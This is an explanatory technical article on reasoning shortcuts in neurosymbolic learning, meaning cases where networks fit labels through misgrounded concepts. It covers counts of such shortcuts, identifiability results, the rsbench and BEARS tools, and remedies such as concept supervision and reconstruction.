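Some of the 26 are more dangerous than others. In 15, the extractor fails to report the pedestrian in at least one of the two situations that include one, so the ambulance would drive on. Another eight only make the ambulance stop unnecessarily at a red light. The other three never cause a wrong decision, because they only get wrong whether the light is also red when a pedestrian is present.

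In general, if *M* states share a label, the extractor can map each one to any of the *M*, which multiplies the number of possible remappings by *M* to the power *M*. If the extractor also has to report green lights, which the rule does not mention, and all eight combinations of the three concepts occur, then six states require "stop" and two require "go", so 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 remappings fit. Adding one concept that has no effect on the label raises the number of shortcuts from 26 to 186,623.

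The network's design also affects the count. Marconato and colleagues show this with the XOR task, in which an image contains two bits and the label says whether they differ. The states 00 and 11 share one label, and 01 and 10 share the other. Each state therefore has two acceptable readings, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 possible remappings give the correct labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut reads 11 as 00 and 10 as 01, and gets the other two states right.

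Now suppose the network has to read each bit separately, using the same function for both. Only four functions are possible: keep the bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. The last two make the bits look equal every time, so they give wrong labels. Keeping the bits is the intended solution. Flipping both fits the labels equally well, so it is the one remaining shortcut. This is the swapped reading that van Krieken and colleagues found in 11 of 20 training runs.

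In the driving task, a similar restriction would remove every shortcut by letting the learned "pedestrian" depend only on real pedestrians and the learned "red light" only on real red lights. But a dashcam image contains the whole scene, so the network can use any part of it for either concept. The restriction is easier to impose on digits because each digit usually has its own image.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The traffic rule is symmetric because exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged. For rules too large to analyse by hand, software can count the shortcuts.

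### Why more data may not help

The 26 shortcuts in the driving task remain even if the training data contain all four states. More images would not rule out any of these wrong extractors, because each one gives the right label for every image. In ordinary supervised learning, more examples help because a wrong function eventually mislabels one. Marconato and colleagues prove that even unlimited data cannot single out the true extractor if the rules assign the same label to several of the possible concept values.

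Gaps in the data make the problem worse. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, the labels don't restrict how the extractor reads that state. The state then has four possible readings instead of three, and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 35.

More data can help if it includes new combinations of concepts and the rule distinguishes between them. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It reads each digit separately with the same function. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to read the four digits, and 59 of them are shortcuts. Adding the example 2 + 4 = 6 leaves six readings. For instance, the network could still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. The example 2 + 2 = 4 then rules out all but the correct reading.

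When the training data contain every pair of digits, addition has no shortcuts for such a network. Pairs of equal digits are enough to fix how it reads each digit. For example, two 7s have the label 14, and the network must read both as the same digit, so it has to read them as 7. Telling whether the sum is odd has many shortcuts. Any reading that keeps even digits even and odd digits odd fits all the labels, and so does any reading that turns even digits into odd ones and odd digits into even ones. There are 2 × 5¹⁰ such readings, or about 19.5 million, even though the data contain all 100 pairs and the network reads each digit separately.

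### Why changing the architecture does not help

The four families of neuro-symbolic systems have the same deterministic shortcuts. Suppose an image labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian, but the extractor assigns probability 1 to a red light and 0 to a pedestrian. DeepProbLog then gives "stop" the maximum probability of 1, the semantic loss is −log 1 = 0, and the rule is completely true in a Logic Tensor Network. Abductive learning looks for the nearest state that explains "stop", which is the one the extractor just produced, so it trains the extractor on its own error.

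None of these methods would change the extractor. The families of methods can differ only when the extractor is uncertain, because spreading probability over several states may be optimal with one reasoning layer but not with another.

Marconato and colleagues proved that, in probabilistic systems, any weighted average of two optimal extractors is also optimal. A single shortcut therefore leads to infinitely many partly wrong solutions, such as one that gives the true reading a probability of 0.7 and the shortcut 0.3. A network that treats the concepts as independent cannot represent all these mixtures (see the earlier section on uncertain concepts).

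### When the labels do determine the concepts

If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, developers can in principle rely on the labels to teach the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues proved an identifiability theorem to this effect, meaning a theorem about when the data leave only one possible solution. For a system with fixed rules, it makes five assumptions besides the absence of deterministic shortcuts:

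- The concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the label, and the rules are correct. This fails if drivers in the data stop for fallen trees but no concept covers fallen trees.
- Every image determines its true concepts. Glare that hides a traffic light violates this.
- Every state has exactly one correct label. The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is not enough if it leaves the car free to stop or go on a clear road.
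- The reasoning layer does not reward hedging. If the extractor divides its probability between two states with different labels, the model must be less certain of any label than if the extractor had chosen one state.
- Training reaches the best possible fit to the full data distribution, not just a good fit to a finite sample.

Under these assumptions, the trained extractor outputs the true concepts for every image that the data distribution can produce. The theorem does not cover images outside that distribution.

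The assumption about hedging is needed because the count covers only extractors that commit to one state. A probabilistic layer satisfies it. If the extractor is split evenly between "clear road" and "pedestrian", the layer gives "stop" and "go" a probability of 0.5 each, so hedging makes the fit worse. Marconato and colleagues state that Logic Tensor Networks also satisfy the assumption if their operators belong to a standard class. The Łukasiewicz version, which belongs to this class, seems to be an exception. An extractor split evenly between "neither" and "both" gives each concept 0.5, which is enough to make "stop" completely true. A network could fit every "stop" label this way without committing to one state.

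In practice, the theorem is most useful for showing engineers what to check. They can inspect the rules and the list of concepts, and for small tasks they can also check the count. The assumption of a perfect fit is harder to justify, because real training stops early and uses a limited number of images.

### When the model learns the label head as well

Concept bottleneck models have no fixed rules, so a wrong label head can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues studied such models trained without concept labels and call the resulting errors joint reasoning shortcuts. The concepts, the head, or both may be wrong, but in each case the model fits the training labels perfectly.

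What counts as a correct solution is less obvious here because, without concept labels, the learned concepts have no names and people have to work out afterwards which is which. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept a model whose concepts are in a different order, or whose concept values are swapped, as long as the head accounts for this. For example, a concept that is active when there is no pedestrian is acceptable if the head treats it as "no pedestrian".

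The driving task shows how much freedom the head adds. A head assigns "stop" or "go" to each of the four learned states. There are 216 combinations of a remapping and a head that give the right labels, compared with 27 when the rule is fixed. Eight of the 216 differ from the intended solution only in the order of the concepts or the meaning of their values, which leaves 208 joint shortcuts. Many of these differ from each other only in what the head assigns to states that the extractor never outputs. If we count those as the same, 100 joint shortcuts remain.

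Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts by computer for the task of telling whether the sum of two digits is odd. In a version with only a few digits, they report 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones, but the joint count drops to about 127 when differences between heads on unused states are ignored. With a few more digits, there are about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and, ignoring the same differences, about 4.2 million joint ones. A learned head thus makes the problem considerably worse, but by a much smaller factor than one would infer from the full joint count.

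A wrongly learned head also causes failures that fixed rules would prevent. The first section described a bottleneck model that reduces each digit to 0 or 1 and subtracts, which works unless an even digit comes before an odd one. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model without any such pairs, its F1 score on the labels was 0.99 for familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 for the missing kind. (F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its finds that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The correct rule would have given the right answer on the missing pairs from the same reduced digits, since 0 + 1 is odd.

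Labelling every digit in the training data raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40. The model had learned to read the digits, but the head still had no training examples for an even digit followed by an odd one. The score reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the head directly on true digit values. Concept supervision therefore does not guarantee that a bottleneck model has learned the right rule.

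### How often training finds a shortcut

Training might favour the intended concepts even when millions of others fit, so we need experiments, not just a count of the shortcuts in a task, to find out how likely a model is to learn one.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared tasks with and without shortcuts. DeepProbLog was given the correct rules, while the bottleneck model had to learn its head, and neither was given concept labels. The third task uses computer-generated scenes with two to four objects, which a logical formula sorts into three classes. The table gives F1 scores for labels before the slash and for concepts after it.

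| Task | DeepProbLog | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Is the sum odd? | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.09 |
| Scenes with objects | 0.99 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.19 |

Both models learned the digits from complete sums, where, in theory, there are no shortcuts, but not from the other labels. The researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as favourably as possible before scoring them, so a simple swap of names does not explain the low concept scores. Across all six models they tested on the second task, label scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 and concept scores from 0.07 to 0.49.

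The models tended to learn simpler concepts than the intended ones. On the second task, several models with learned heads got about 20 per cent of the digits right, as expected if a network uses only two of the ten digit values, one for even digits and one for odd. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple functions. Such a bias would explain why training finds some of the solutions that fit the labels more often than others. Here it leads to the wrong ones, because the label depends only on parity.

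In earlier experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested whether complete data prevent shortcuts. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on two tasks, using every possible combination of concepts, and kept only runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the task was to tell whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, all the runs they kept had learned a shortcut. When it was to add two digits, between 82.9 and 100 per cent had, depending on the system.

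The result for addition seems to contradict the table because these networks did not have to read each digit separately. They could, for instance, read a 3 and a 6 as a 4 and a 5. When the researchers imposed separate reading, the share of shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks. This agrees with the count for addition and with the count for three bits when one function reads all three. Flipping all three bits changes whether the number of 1s is odd, so the shortcut from the two-bit task no longer works.

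Reading each digit separately was not enough when the data had gaps. In a further test, the networks learned addition from 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. They could swap even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. On a scale from 0 to 100, the three systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the labels (the sums) but no more than 0.3 on the concepts (the digits), because they misread nearly every digit.

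Evidence from real images is harder to interpret. Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on frames from real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. For some actions, the extractor produced the same symbolic state for every training image, regardless of what was in the scene.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap between 39.4 and 100. Some of the concept labels in this collection are poor, and even an extractor trained directly on them scored only 60.3. A model that scores 71.4 on the actions also falls well short of the perfect fit in the formal definition. The comparison between the two models is more informative. When the researchers froze the extractor with the better concepts and applied the same rules to its output, it scored 64.8 on the actions, compared with 71.4 for the model with the worse concepts.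 A developer who chose between them by action score would therefore have picked the model with the worse concepts.

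## How can wrongly learned concepts be detected?

Testing a network on new images exposes most errors but not reasoning shortcuts, because the final labels are still correct on new images like those used in training. The model's confidence in its labels doesn't reveal the shortcuts either. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained three neuro-symbolic systems on sums of digits from 0 to 4. All three got at least 90 per cent of the sums right, and their confidence in the sums was off by only one or two percentage points on average. But they read only about 43 per cent of the digits correctly.

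Before training, an engineer can check whether the rules and the data allow more than one interpretation of the concepts. After training, the engineer can compare the learned concepts with labelled ones or examine the model's confidence in them.

### Counting readings by computer

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight test tasks with software for finding shortcuts. Its counting program, countrss, encodes the counting problem from the previous section as a logical formula. The variables record which learned value stands for each true value. The formula requires every true value to have exactly one learned counterpart, and the rules to give the correct label for every training example. Each solution is one reading that fits the labels, and a model counter counts the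 solutions. The intended reading is one of them, so the task has shortcuts if the count exceeds 1. For larger tasks, the program can approximate the count.

The paper demonstrates this on images of three bits. When the data contain all eight combinations, 6 readings fit the task "are all three bits 1?" and 24 fit "is the number of 1s odd?". One can reproduce both figures by assuming that each learned bit depends on a different true bit, which gives six ways to match them up. The first task allows no flipped bits, while the second also allows flipping any two. This gives the second task four options for each matching (no flip or one of three pairs), so 6 × 4 = 24 readings. If the data contain only one example, the second task has 192 readings. The first has 48 if the example's label is "yes" and 336 if it is "no".

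As with two bits, the counts depend on the network's design. If the network could read the three bits jointly, it could interpret any state as any other with the same label. Then 7⁷ = 823,543 readings would fit the first task and 4⁸ = 65,536 the second, so the first task, which looked less ambiguous, would become the more ambiguous one. An engineer therefore needs to know the architecture before relying on a count. Like the identifiability theorem, the program assumes one true state per image and one correct label per state. It works for all rsbench tasks except BDD-OIA, which uses real driving scenes.

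### Checking whether only one mapping is valid

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* treats the same problem as constraint satisfaction, which means searching for values that meet a list of conditions. In its main example, a network has four outputs, *n*₀ to *n*₃, which we can think of as its responses to images of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A mapping *φ* assigns a digit to each output. The training data require

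*φ*(*n*₀) + *φ*(*n*₃) = 3 and *φ*(*n*₁) + *φ*(*n*₂) = 3.

The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2, 3), but (0, 2, 1, 3) also meets both conditions, although it swaps 1 and 2. Four ordered pairs of digits add up to 3. The outputs *n*₀ and *n*₃ can take any of these pairs, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ then take the two remaining digits in either order. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid mappings, of which seven are shortcuts. If outputs could share a digit, there would be 16 valid mappings.

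The researchers prove that a mapping can be unique only if swapping two concepts never turns one valid mapping into another. They call this condition discrimination. The example fails it because 1 and 2 can be swapped. Passing it does not guarantee a unique mapping, however. Suppose a network must name the three colours of a traffic light, given only that green follows red, yellow follows green and red follows yellow. Swapping two names breaks this order, but the order still holds if the network calls red lights green, green lights yellow and yellow lights red. The researchers use a numerical version of this rotation to prove that discrimination is not sufficient. Nobody has yet found a general condition that guarantees a unique mapping and is easy to check from the rules.

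Without such a condition, a program has to search for other valid mappings. Deciding whether the intended mapping is the only valid one is coNP-complete. A single alternative disproves uniqueness and is quick to check, but no known method can always quickly prove that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as the model counting used in probabilistic reasoning.

The verification algorithm uses answer set programming, a language for describing search problems so that a solver can list their solutions. It first checks that the intended mapping satisfies all the conditions. It then excludes this mapping and searches for another that does. If it finds none, the intended mapping is unique. Otherwise, it outputs a list of shortcuts.

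A second algorithm repairs the task. It picks a shortcut, finds an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended mapping, and fixes that output to its intended value. It repeats this until no shortcut remains. In the example, fixing *φ*(*n*₁) = 1 also determines *φ*(*n*₂) = 2 and leaves two mappings, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0). (The paper's introduction gives the number as four, which would be right only if outputs could share a digit.) Fixing *φ*(*n*₀) = 0 then removes the last shortcut. Somebody has to supply these values, for instance by labelling images of 1 and 0. The algorithm does not always find the smallest set of values to fix, and the researchers prove that finding the smallest set from a given list of options is NP-hard.

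The algorithms were tested on simplified versions of the eight rsbench tasks. The solver stopped after 10,000 mappings, and each check took about half a second or less.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two bits different? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of even or of odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
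| Scenes with objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Driving, two versions | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The results on driving come from eight hand-made examples. The full data might rule out many of these mappings. For the coloured shapes, the researchers also reduced the number of concepts from 18 to 8.

Repair removed every shortcut in six of the eight tasks. In one of the two driving tasks, it had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to supplying the meaning of every concept. It failed on the other driving task and on the scenes with objects, even after 100 rounds. These failures are puzzling because each round of the published procedure fixes an output that earlier rounds did not fix, so 21 rounds should be enough for 21 outputs.

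The greater weakness is the assumption that mappings are one-to-one, because nothing forces a network to map different digits to different concepts. In the second task, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The one-to-one check finds no shortcuts, but a network can read both 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, and still get every sum right. The systems of Marconato and colleagues misread more than half of the digits on this task. An engineer should therefore run the check without the one-to-one assumption, unless the architecture enforces it.

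### Comparing learned concepts with labelled ones

A count shows which errors are possible, but finding out which one occurred requires examining the trained model. The most direct test is to label the concepts in a sample of images and calculate the extractor's accuracy. Ten labelled pedestrians are enough to reveal a gross error, such as reading every pedestrian as a red light. Errors in rare situations are easier to miss. If one image in 200 shows a pedestrian at a red light, a random sample of 100 images has a 61 per cent chance of containing none, so it is better to select such images deliberately.

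A confusion matrix shows what the extractor confuses with what. It has a row for each true state and a column for each predicted one. For the car in the previous section that reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, three rows have all their entries in the column "red light, no pedestrian". rsbench summarises this merging of states in a single number,

collapse = 1 − *p*/*m*,

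where *p* is the number of different states the extractor outputs and *m* is the number of states that occur in the true concepts, the outputs or both. The car outputs only two of four states, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. An extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all four states and has a collapse of 0, although it gets both concepts wrong. High collapse is thus a warning sign, but low collapse is no proof of correct grounding. A state also counts as used if the extractor outputs it just once by mistake.

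Bortolotti and colleagues evaluated several models, and each cell in the table gives the F1 score for labels, the F1 score for concepts, and the collapse. The driving scenes are computer-generated.

| Model | Sums of even or of odd digits | Coloured shapes | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.49 / 0.86 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.46 / 0.81 |
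| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.61 / 0.68 |

On the coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks showed no collapse but scored only 0.35 on concepts, so they must have confused concepts without merging them. The bottleneck model learned the best concepts on all three tasks, partly because it was the only model given some concept labels, but it had the worst label scores on two of the tasks.

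For a network without named concepts, rsbench trains a simple classifier to find each concept in the network's internal values. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that this method can miss concepts the network has learned, so a low score may be due to the classifier rather than the network.

Labels from a task with different rules can reveal a shortcut. When the researchers applied the ambulance's rules to the computer-generated scenes, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72. This test needs no concept labels, but it finds only errors that matter under the new rules, and a lower score doesn't show which concept is wrong.

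### Making several models disagree

BEARS, the method of Marconato and colleagues, leaves the shortcuts in place and tries to make the model uncertain about the concepts they affect. Suppose two extractors both recognise green lights. Extractor A reports every pedestrian and every red light as a red light, and extractor B reports both as a pedestrian. Each is completely certain and always leads to the right action. BEARS averages their outputs:

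| On the road | Extractor A | Extractor B | Average | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Green light | Green light | Green light, 100% | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | 50% each | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Pedestrian | 50% each | Stop |

The averaged probabilities are 0 or 100 per cent for green lights, which both extractors get right, and intermediate for red lights and pedestrians, which the rule does not distinguish. They are also well calibrated if red lights and pedestrians are equally common, because "pedestrian" is then correct in half of the cases where its probability is 50 per cent. The car still stops with certainty, because both possible states require it to. The system must average whole states to get this result, because two independent concepts at 50 per cent each would give "stop" a probability of only 75 per cent.

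To obtain extractors that disagree, BEARS trains them one after another. Extractor number *t* maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + *γ*₁ × KL(*p*ₜ ‖ *p̄*) + *γ*₂ × *H*(*p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is its distribution over concepts and *p̄* is the average of all the extractors so far, including itself. The first term rewards correct labels. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to reward disagreement with the average. The third rewards uncertainty within the new extractor, and the weights *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the balance.

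In theory, capturing all the ambiguity may require as many extractors as there are readings that fit the labels. Marconato and colleagues used five to ten, and training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors. They compared BEARS with other ways of making networks less overconfident, including an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ but are not trained to disagree about concepts. The table shows the percentage calibration error for digits in the task that uses digits 0 to 4. The figure before the slash is for the kinds of sum in the training data, and the figure after it is for other sums.

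| System | Alone | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69 / 87 | 64 / 77 | 37 / 38 |
| Semantic loss | 71 / 88 | 64 / 78 | 38 / 37 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 70 / 87 | 69 / 87 | 36 / 32 |

BEARS roughly halved the error on familiar sums, but the remaining gap of more than 35 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. For DeepProbLog, the calibration error of the sums themselves rose from 2 to 9 per cent. As the researchers wanted, the ensemble was confident about the digit 0 and uncertain about the others. By their account, the data determine only the 0.

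On real driving scenes, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 84 to 58 per cent for all concepts together, and from 75 to 14 per cent for the concepts that determine whether the car drives on or stops.

Agreement among the extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement. With thousands of possible shortcuts, a few extractors may all learn the same wrong meaning for a concept, and their average will then be wrong with high confidence.

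### Representing the uncertainty in one model

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues introduced in 2025, pursue the same aim with a single model. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues list diffusion alongside ensembles as a way to make a system aware of its shortcuts. Because such a model fills in the concepts over several steps, it could first select "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" with equal probability for an image labelled "stop". It would then add "no red light" to "pedestrian", or "red light" to "no pedestrian". Every completed state requires the car to stop, and over many repetitions "pedestrian" and "red light" each appear half the time, as in the average of the two extractors.

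This design makes it possible to represent such uncertainty, but, as with the autoregressive models described earlier, training must also produce it.

### What a user can do with the uncertainty

If the ambulance in the emergency example uses the average of extractors A and B, it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 50 per cent each, whichever is present. The system can then hand over to a driver or stop to be safe, which prevents the accident that extractor A alone would have caused. But if it stops whenever it is unsure, the ambulance also stops at every red light, because the average still cannot tell a red light from a pedestrian.

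Correcting the concepts requires new information, and the model's uncertainty can help choose which objects to label. In a test with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with ten labelled red squares, then requested concept labels for the objects about which the model was least certain. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90 per cent after 50 requests. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, it levelled off at about 75 per cent, no better than with randomly chosen objects.

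## What makes a model learn the intended concepts, and at what price?

A reasoning shortcut persists through training because the rules give the same label to several symbolic states, the training loss doesn't distinguish between them, and nothing prevents the network from confusing them. Marconato and colleagues classify the known remedies by which of these causes they address. In the driving task, the traffic rule leaves 27 ways to read the four possible situations, and only one is intended. The table shows how many remain after adding a single remedy, assuming the data contain all four situations and training succeeds perfectly.

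| Remedy | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" situations | 9 |
| Reconstructing the image from the concepts | 6 |
| Training on the ambulance's decisions as well | 4 |
| Reading each concept from its own part of the image | 1 |

### Tightening the rules

Some rules make shortcuts impossible. If the label is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, the four states have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label corresponds to exactly one state. Developers can rarely choose such a label, but they can add rules about the concepts.

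Suppose the extractor also reports green lights, and we add a rule that a light is never red and green at once. An extractor that reports a pedestrian at a green light as a red light breaks this rule, unless it also fails to report the green light. If the data contain all six permitted combinations, the new rule cuts the number of shortcuts from 5,183 to 1,023. The rule requires no labels, but somebody has to find one that is both true and useful. Addition allows no such extra rule, because any change to its rule would make it a different operation.

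Alternatively, developers can train one extractor on several tasks that share concepts, so that it has to satisfy all their rules together. An extractor trained on the decisions of both the car and the ambulance can no longer confuse a lone pedestrian with a lone red light, because the ambulance stops only for the pedestrian. The three remaining shortcuts are the harmless ones from the earlier count.

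Some second tasks rule out more unintended readings than others. In the earlier example with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the labels allow 60 readings. Also asking whether the first digit is larger leaves 15, while asking for the product instead leaves four. Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading, but neither changes when the digits trade places, so a network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. Using all three tasks does leave only the intended reading. Each extra task needs its own labels, and nobody has an efficient general method for designing tasks that remove the shortcuts.

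### Rules that are satisfied trivially

A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A, then B" by never reporting A. Takemura and Inoue (2026) distinguish this from wrong mappings between concepts and things in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. In one test, they removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A network that never classifies a turned image as a 9 satisfies this rule without learning what a 6 looks like.

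Their remedy changes how the rules enter training. A matrix has one row per rule, and its columns stand for elementary statements, such as "this image is a 6", and their negations. Each statement corresponds to one network output. For a prohibition, the row derives an alarm whenever the forbidden combination holds, and training pushes the alarm towards zero. If the network gives probability *p* to "the turned image is a 9" and *q* to "the original is a 6", the alarm works out as

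max(0, *p* − *q*).

The table gives percentages for test images of 6s. DeepStochLog is a system based on probabilistic grammars.

| System | 6s recognised | Turned 6s not classified as 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Semantic loss | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 7.8 | 99.6 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7 | 35.0 |
| Matrix method | 92.3 | 77.7 |

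Three established systems learned little more than to avoid the 9. The matrix method learned the 6, though DeepStochLog did slightly better. The gap was larger when the hidden digit was a 9, with the matrix method at 65.6 per cent and DeepStochLog at 96.2 per cent. On a second dataset of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised only 42.4 per cent of the 6s.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to an encoding that forces each statement to be nearly true or nearly false, so that the network has to classify the digit. The formula doesn't support this, because the alarm is zero whenever *q* is at least as large as *p*, including when both are zero, so the trivial solution is still not penalised. The slopes may matter more, since raising *q* reduces the alarm as quickly as lowering *p* does, whereas the semantic loss lowers *p* faster than it raises *q* as long as *q* is small. Another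 system, NeurASP, also ties each output to one statement but recognised none of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue accept that such ties are not enough by themselves.

The test for wrong mappings used the four sums of digits from 0 to 4 described earlier. Both shortcuts in that task read 0 and 1 correctly and misread every other digit. The matrix method read 41.1 per cent of the digits correctly, almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s among the test images, so it had evidently learned a shortcut. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 raised the score to 68.3 per cent, and also adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 raised it to 99.5 per cent. In theory, the first added sum already determines every digit, so the later gain must come from easier training and not from fewer shortcuts.

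DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 per cent throughout. A shortcut would have given it about 41 per cent, so it must have failed to fit even 0 + 0 = 0, and its score doesn't show how prone it is to shortcuts. In the paper's printed encoding, the rule for the sum 5 also specifies the pair (2, 3), which gives the system the digit in each image, much as a concept label would. Taken literally, this rule and the first four would together have determined the digits, so the experiments may have used a looser version.

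### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is concept supervision. In the driving task, labelling each additional "stop" situation divides the number of possible readings by three, so labelling all three situations leaves only the intended reading. But a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still misidentify the concepts in the others. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations.

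Several other remedies need no concept labels. One is reconstruction, which adds a second network, a decoder, that must redraw the image from the concepts. If the extractor maps pedestrians and red lights to the same concept, the decoder lacks the information to redraw the right one. Reconstruction therefore rules out merging concepts but not swapping them, so six readings remain in the driving task. Redrawing a street scene from a few concepts is much harder than redrawing a digit, and Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for complex real images.

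Once merging is impossible, a few labels can identify which concept each output represents. An image with only a pedestrian and another with only a red light would show which of the six readings the extractor has learned, and the developer could rename its outputs. Renaming cannot repair an extractor that has merged two concepts, because its output no longer distinguishes them.

Contrastive learning rewards the extractor for giving the same concepts to two versions of an image, for example a digit and a slightly shifted copy, and different concepts to different images. It discourages merging much as reconstruction does and is easier to train, but it has no formal guarantee. The developer has to choose alterations that preserve the meaning, since turning a 6 upside down produces a 9. The method can also reward the extractor for giving different concepts to two images that both show a 3.

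An entropy term rewards the network for using all concept values about equally often, averaged over a batch of images, while still allowing each prediction to be certain. The term takes little computation and discourages the network from labelling everything a red light, but it doesn't favour correct labels over swapped ones. An even spread is also the wrong target if pedestrians are rare.

Smoothing limits the network's confidence, so it cannot rely fully on a single shortcut. But the network can give "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each and still predict "stop" with certainty. Smoothing also conflicts with concept labels and reconstruction, because both reward definite concepts.

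*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares some of these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the task is to add two even or two odd digits. Its "concept labels" cover every 4 and every 9 in the training data. The table gives F1 scores for the digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
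| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Concept labels | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The low scores for concept labels alone are surprising. If a network reads each digit separately, knowing the 4 should determine every other even digit, because 4 + 6 = 10 gives the 6, 4 + 8 = 12 gives the 8, and these lead to the 0 and the 2. DeepProbLog's score of 0.01 is so low that it can hardly have learned even the 4s and 9s. Training can thus still reach a bad solution when a remedy removes the shortcuts in theory. The entropy term probably helps by keeping the network from settling on a few digits early in training. Adding reconstruction to the other two remedies made almost no difference.

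### Restricting the network

Processing each object separately limits what the network can confuse, and in the XOR task it cut the number of shortcuts from 15 to one. It also lets the network use the same parameters for every object, so it needs fewer examples.

Processing objects separately requires finding them first. In a street scene, somebody has to draw boxes around the road users or rely on a detection program, whose errors then enter the training. Even then, separate processing is often not enough for a model to learn the intended concepts. In Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave all their models a detector that isolated each shape, and separate networks for shape and colour. Without further help, the concept scores were only 0.20 to 0.25.

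### When do correct labels guarantee correct concepts?

Developers can measure how often the final labels are wrong, but in general they cannot infer from this how often the concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem by Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) for networks that can represent any reading. If even one label in the data fits more than one symbolic state, then for any limit, some extractor makes no label errors but has a concept loss above it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the extractor gives to the true state, so it grows without bound as the extractor becomes more certain that a pedestrian is a red light.

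The situation improves if the same network reads each input separately. The overview also presents results by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) for this case. They call a rule that combines *k* inputs *k*-unambiguous if, when all the inputs have the same value, different values always give different labels.

| Both bits are 0 | Both bits are 1 | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Sum: unambiguous |
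| "not different" | "not different" | XOR: ambiguous |

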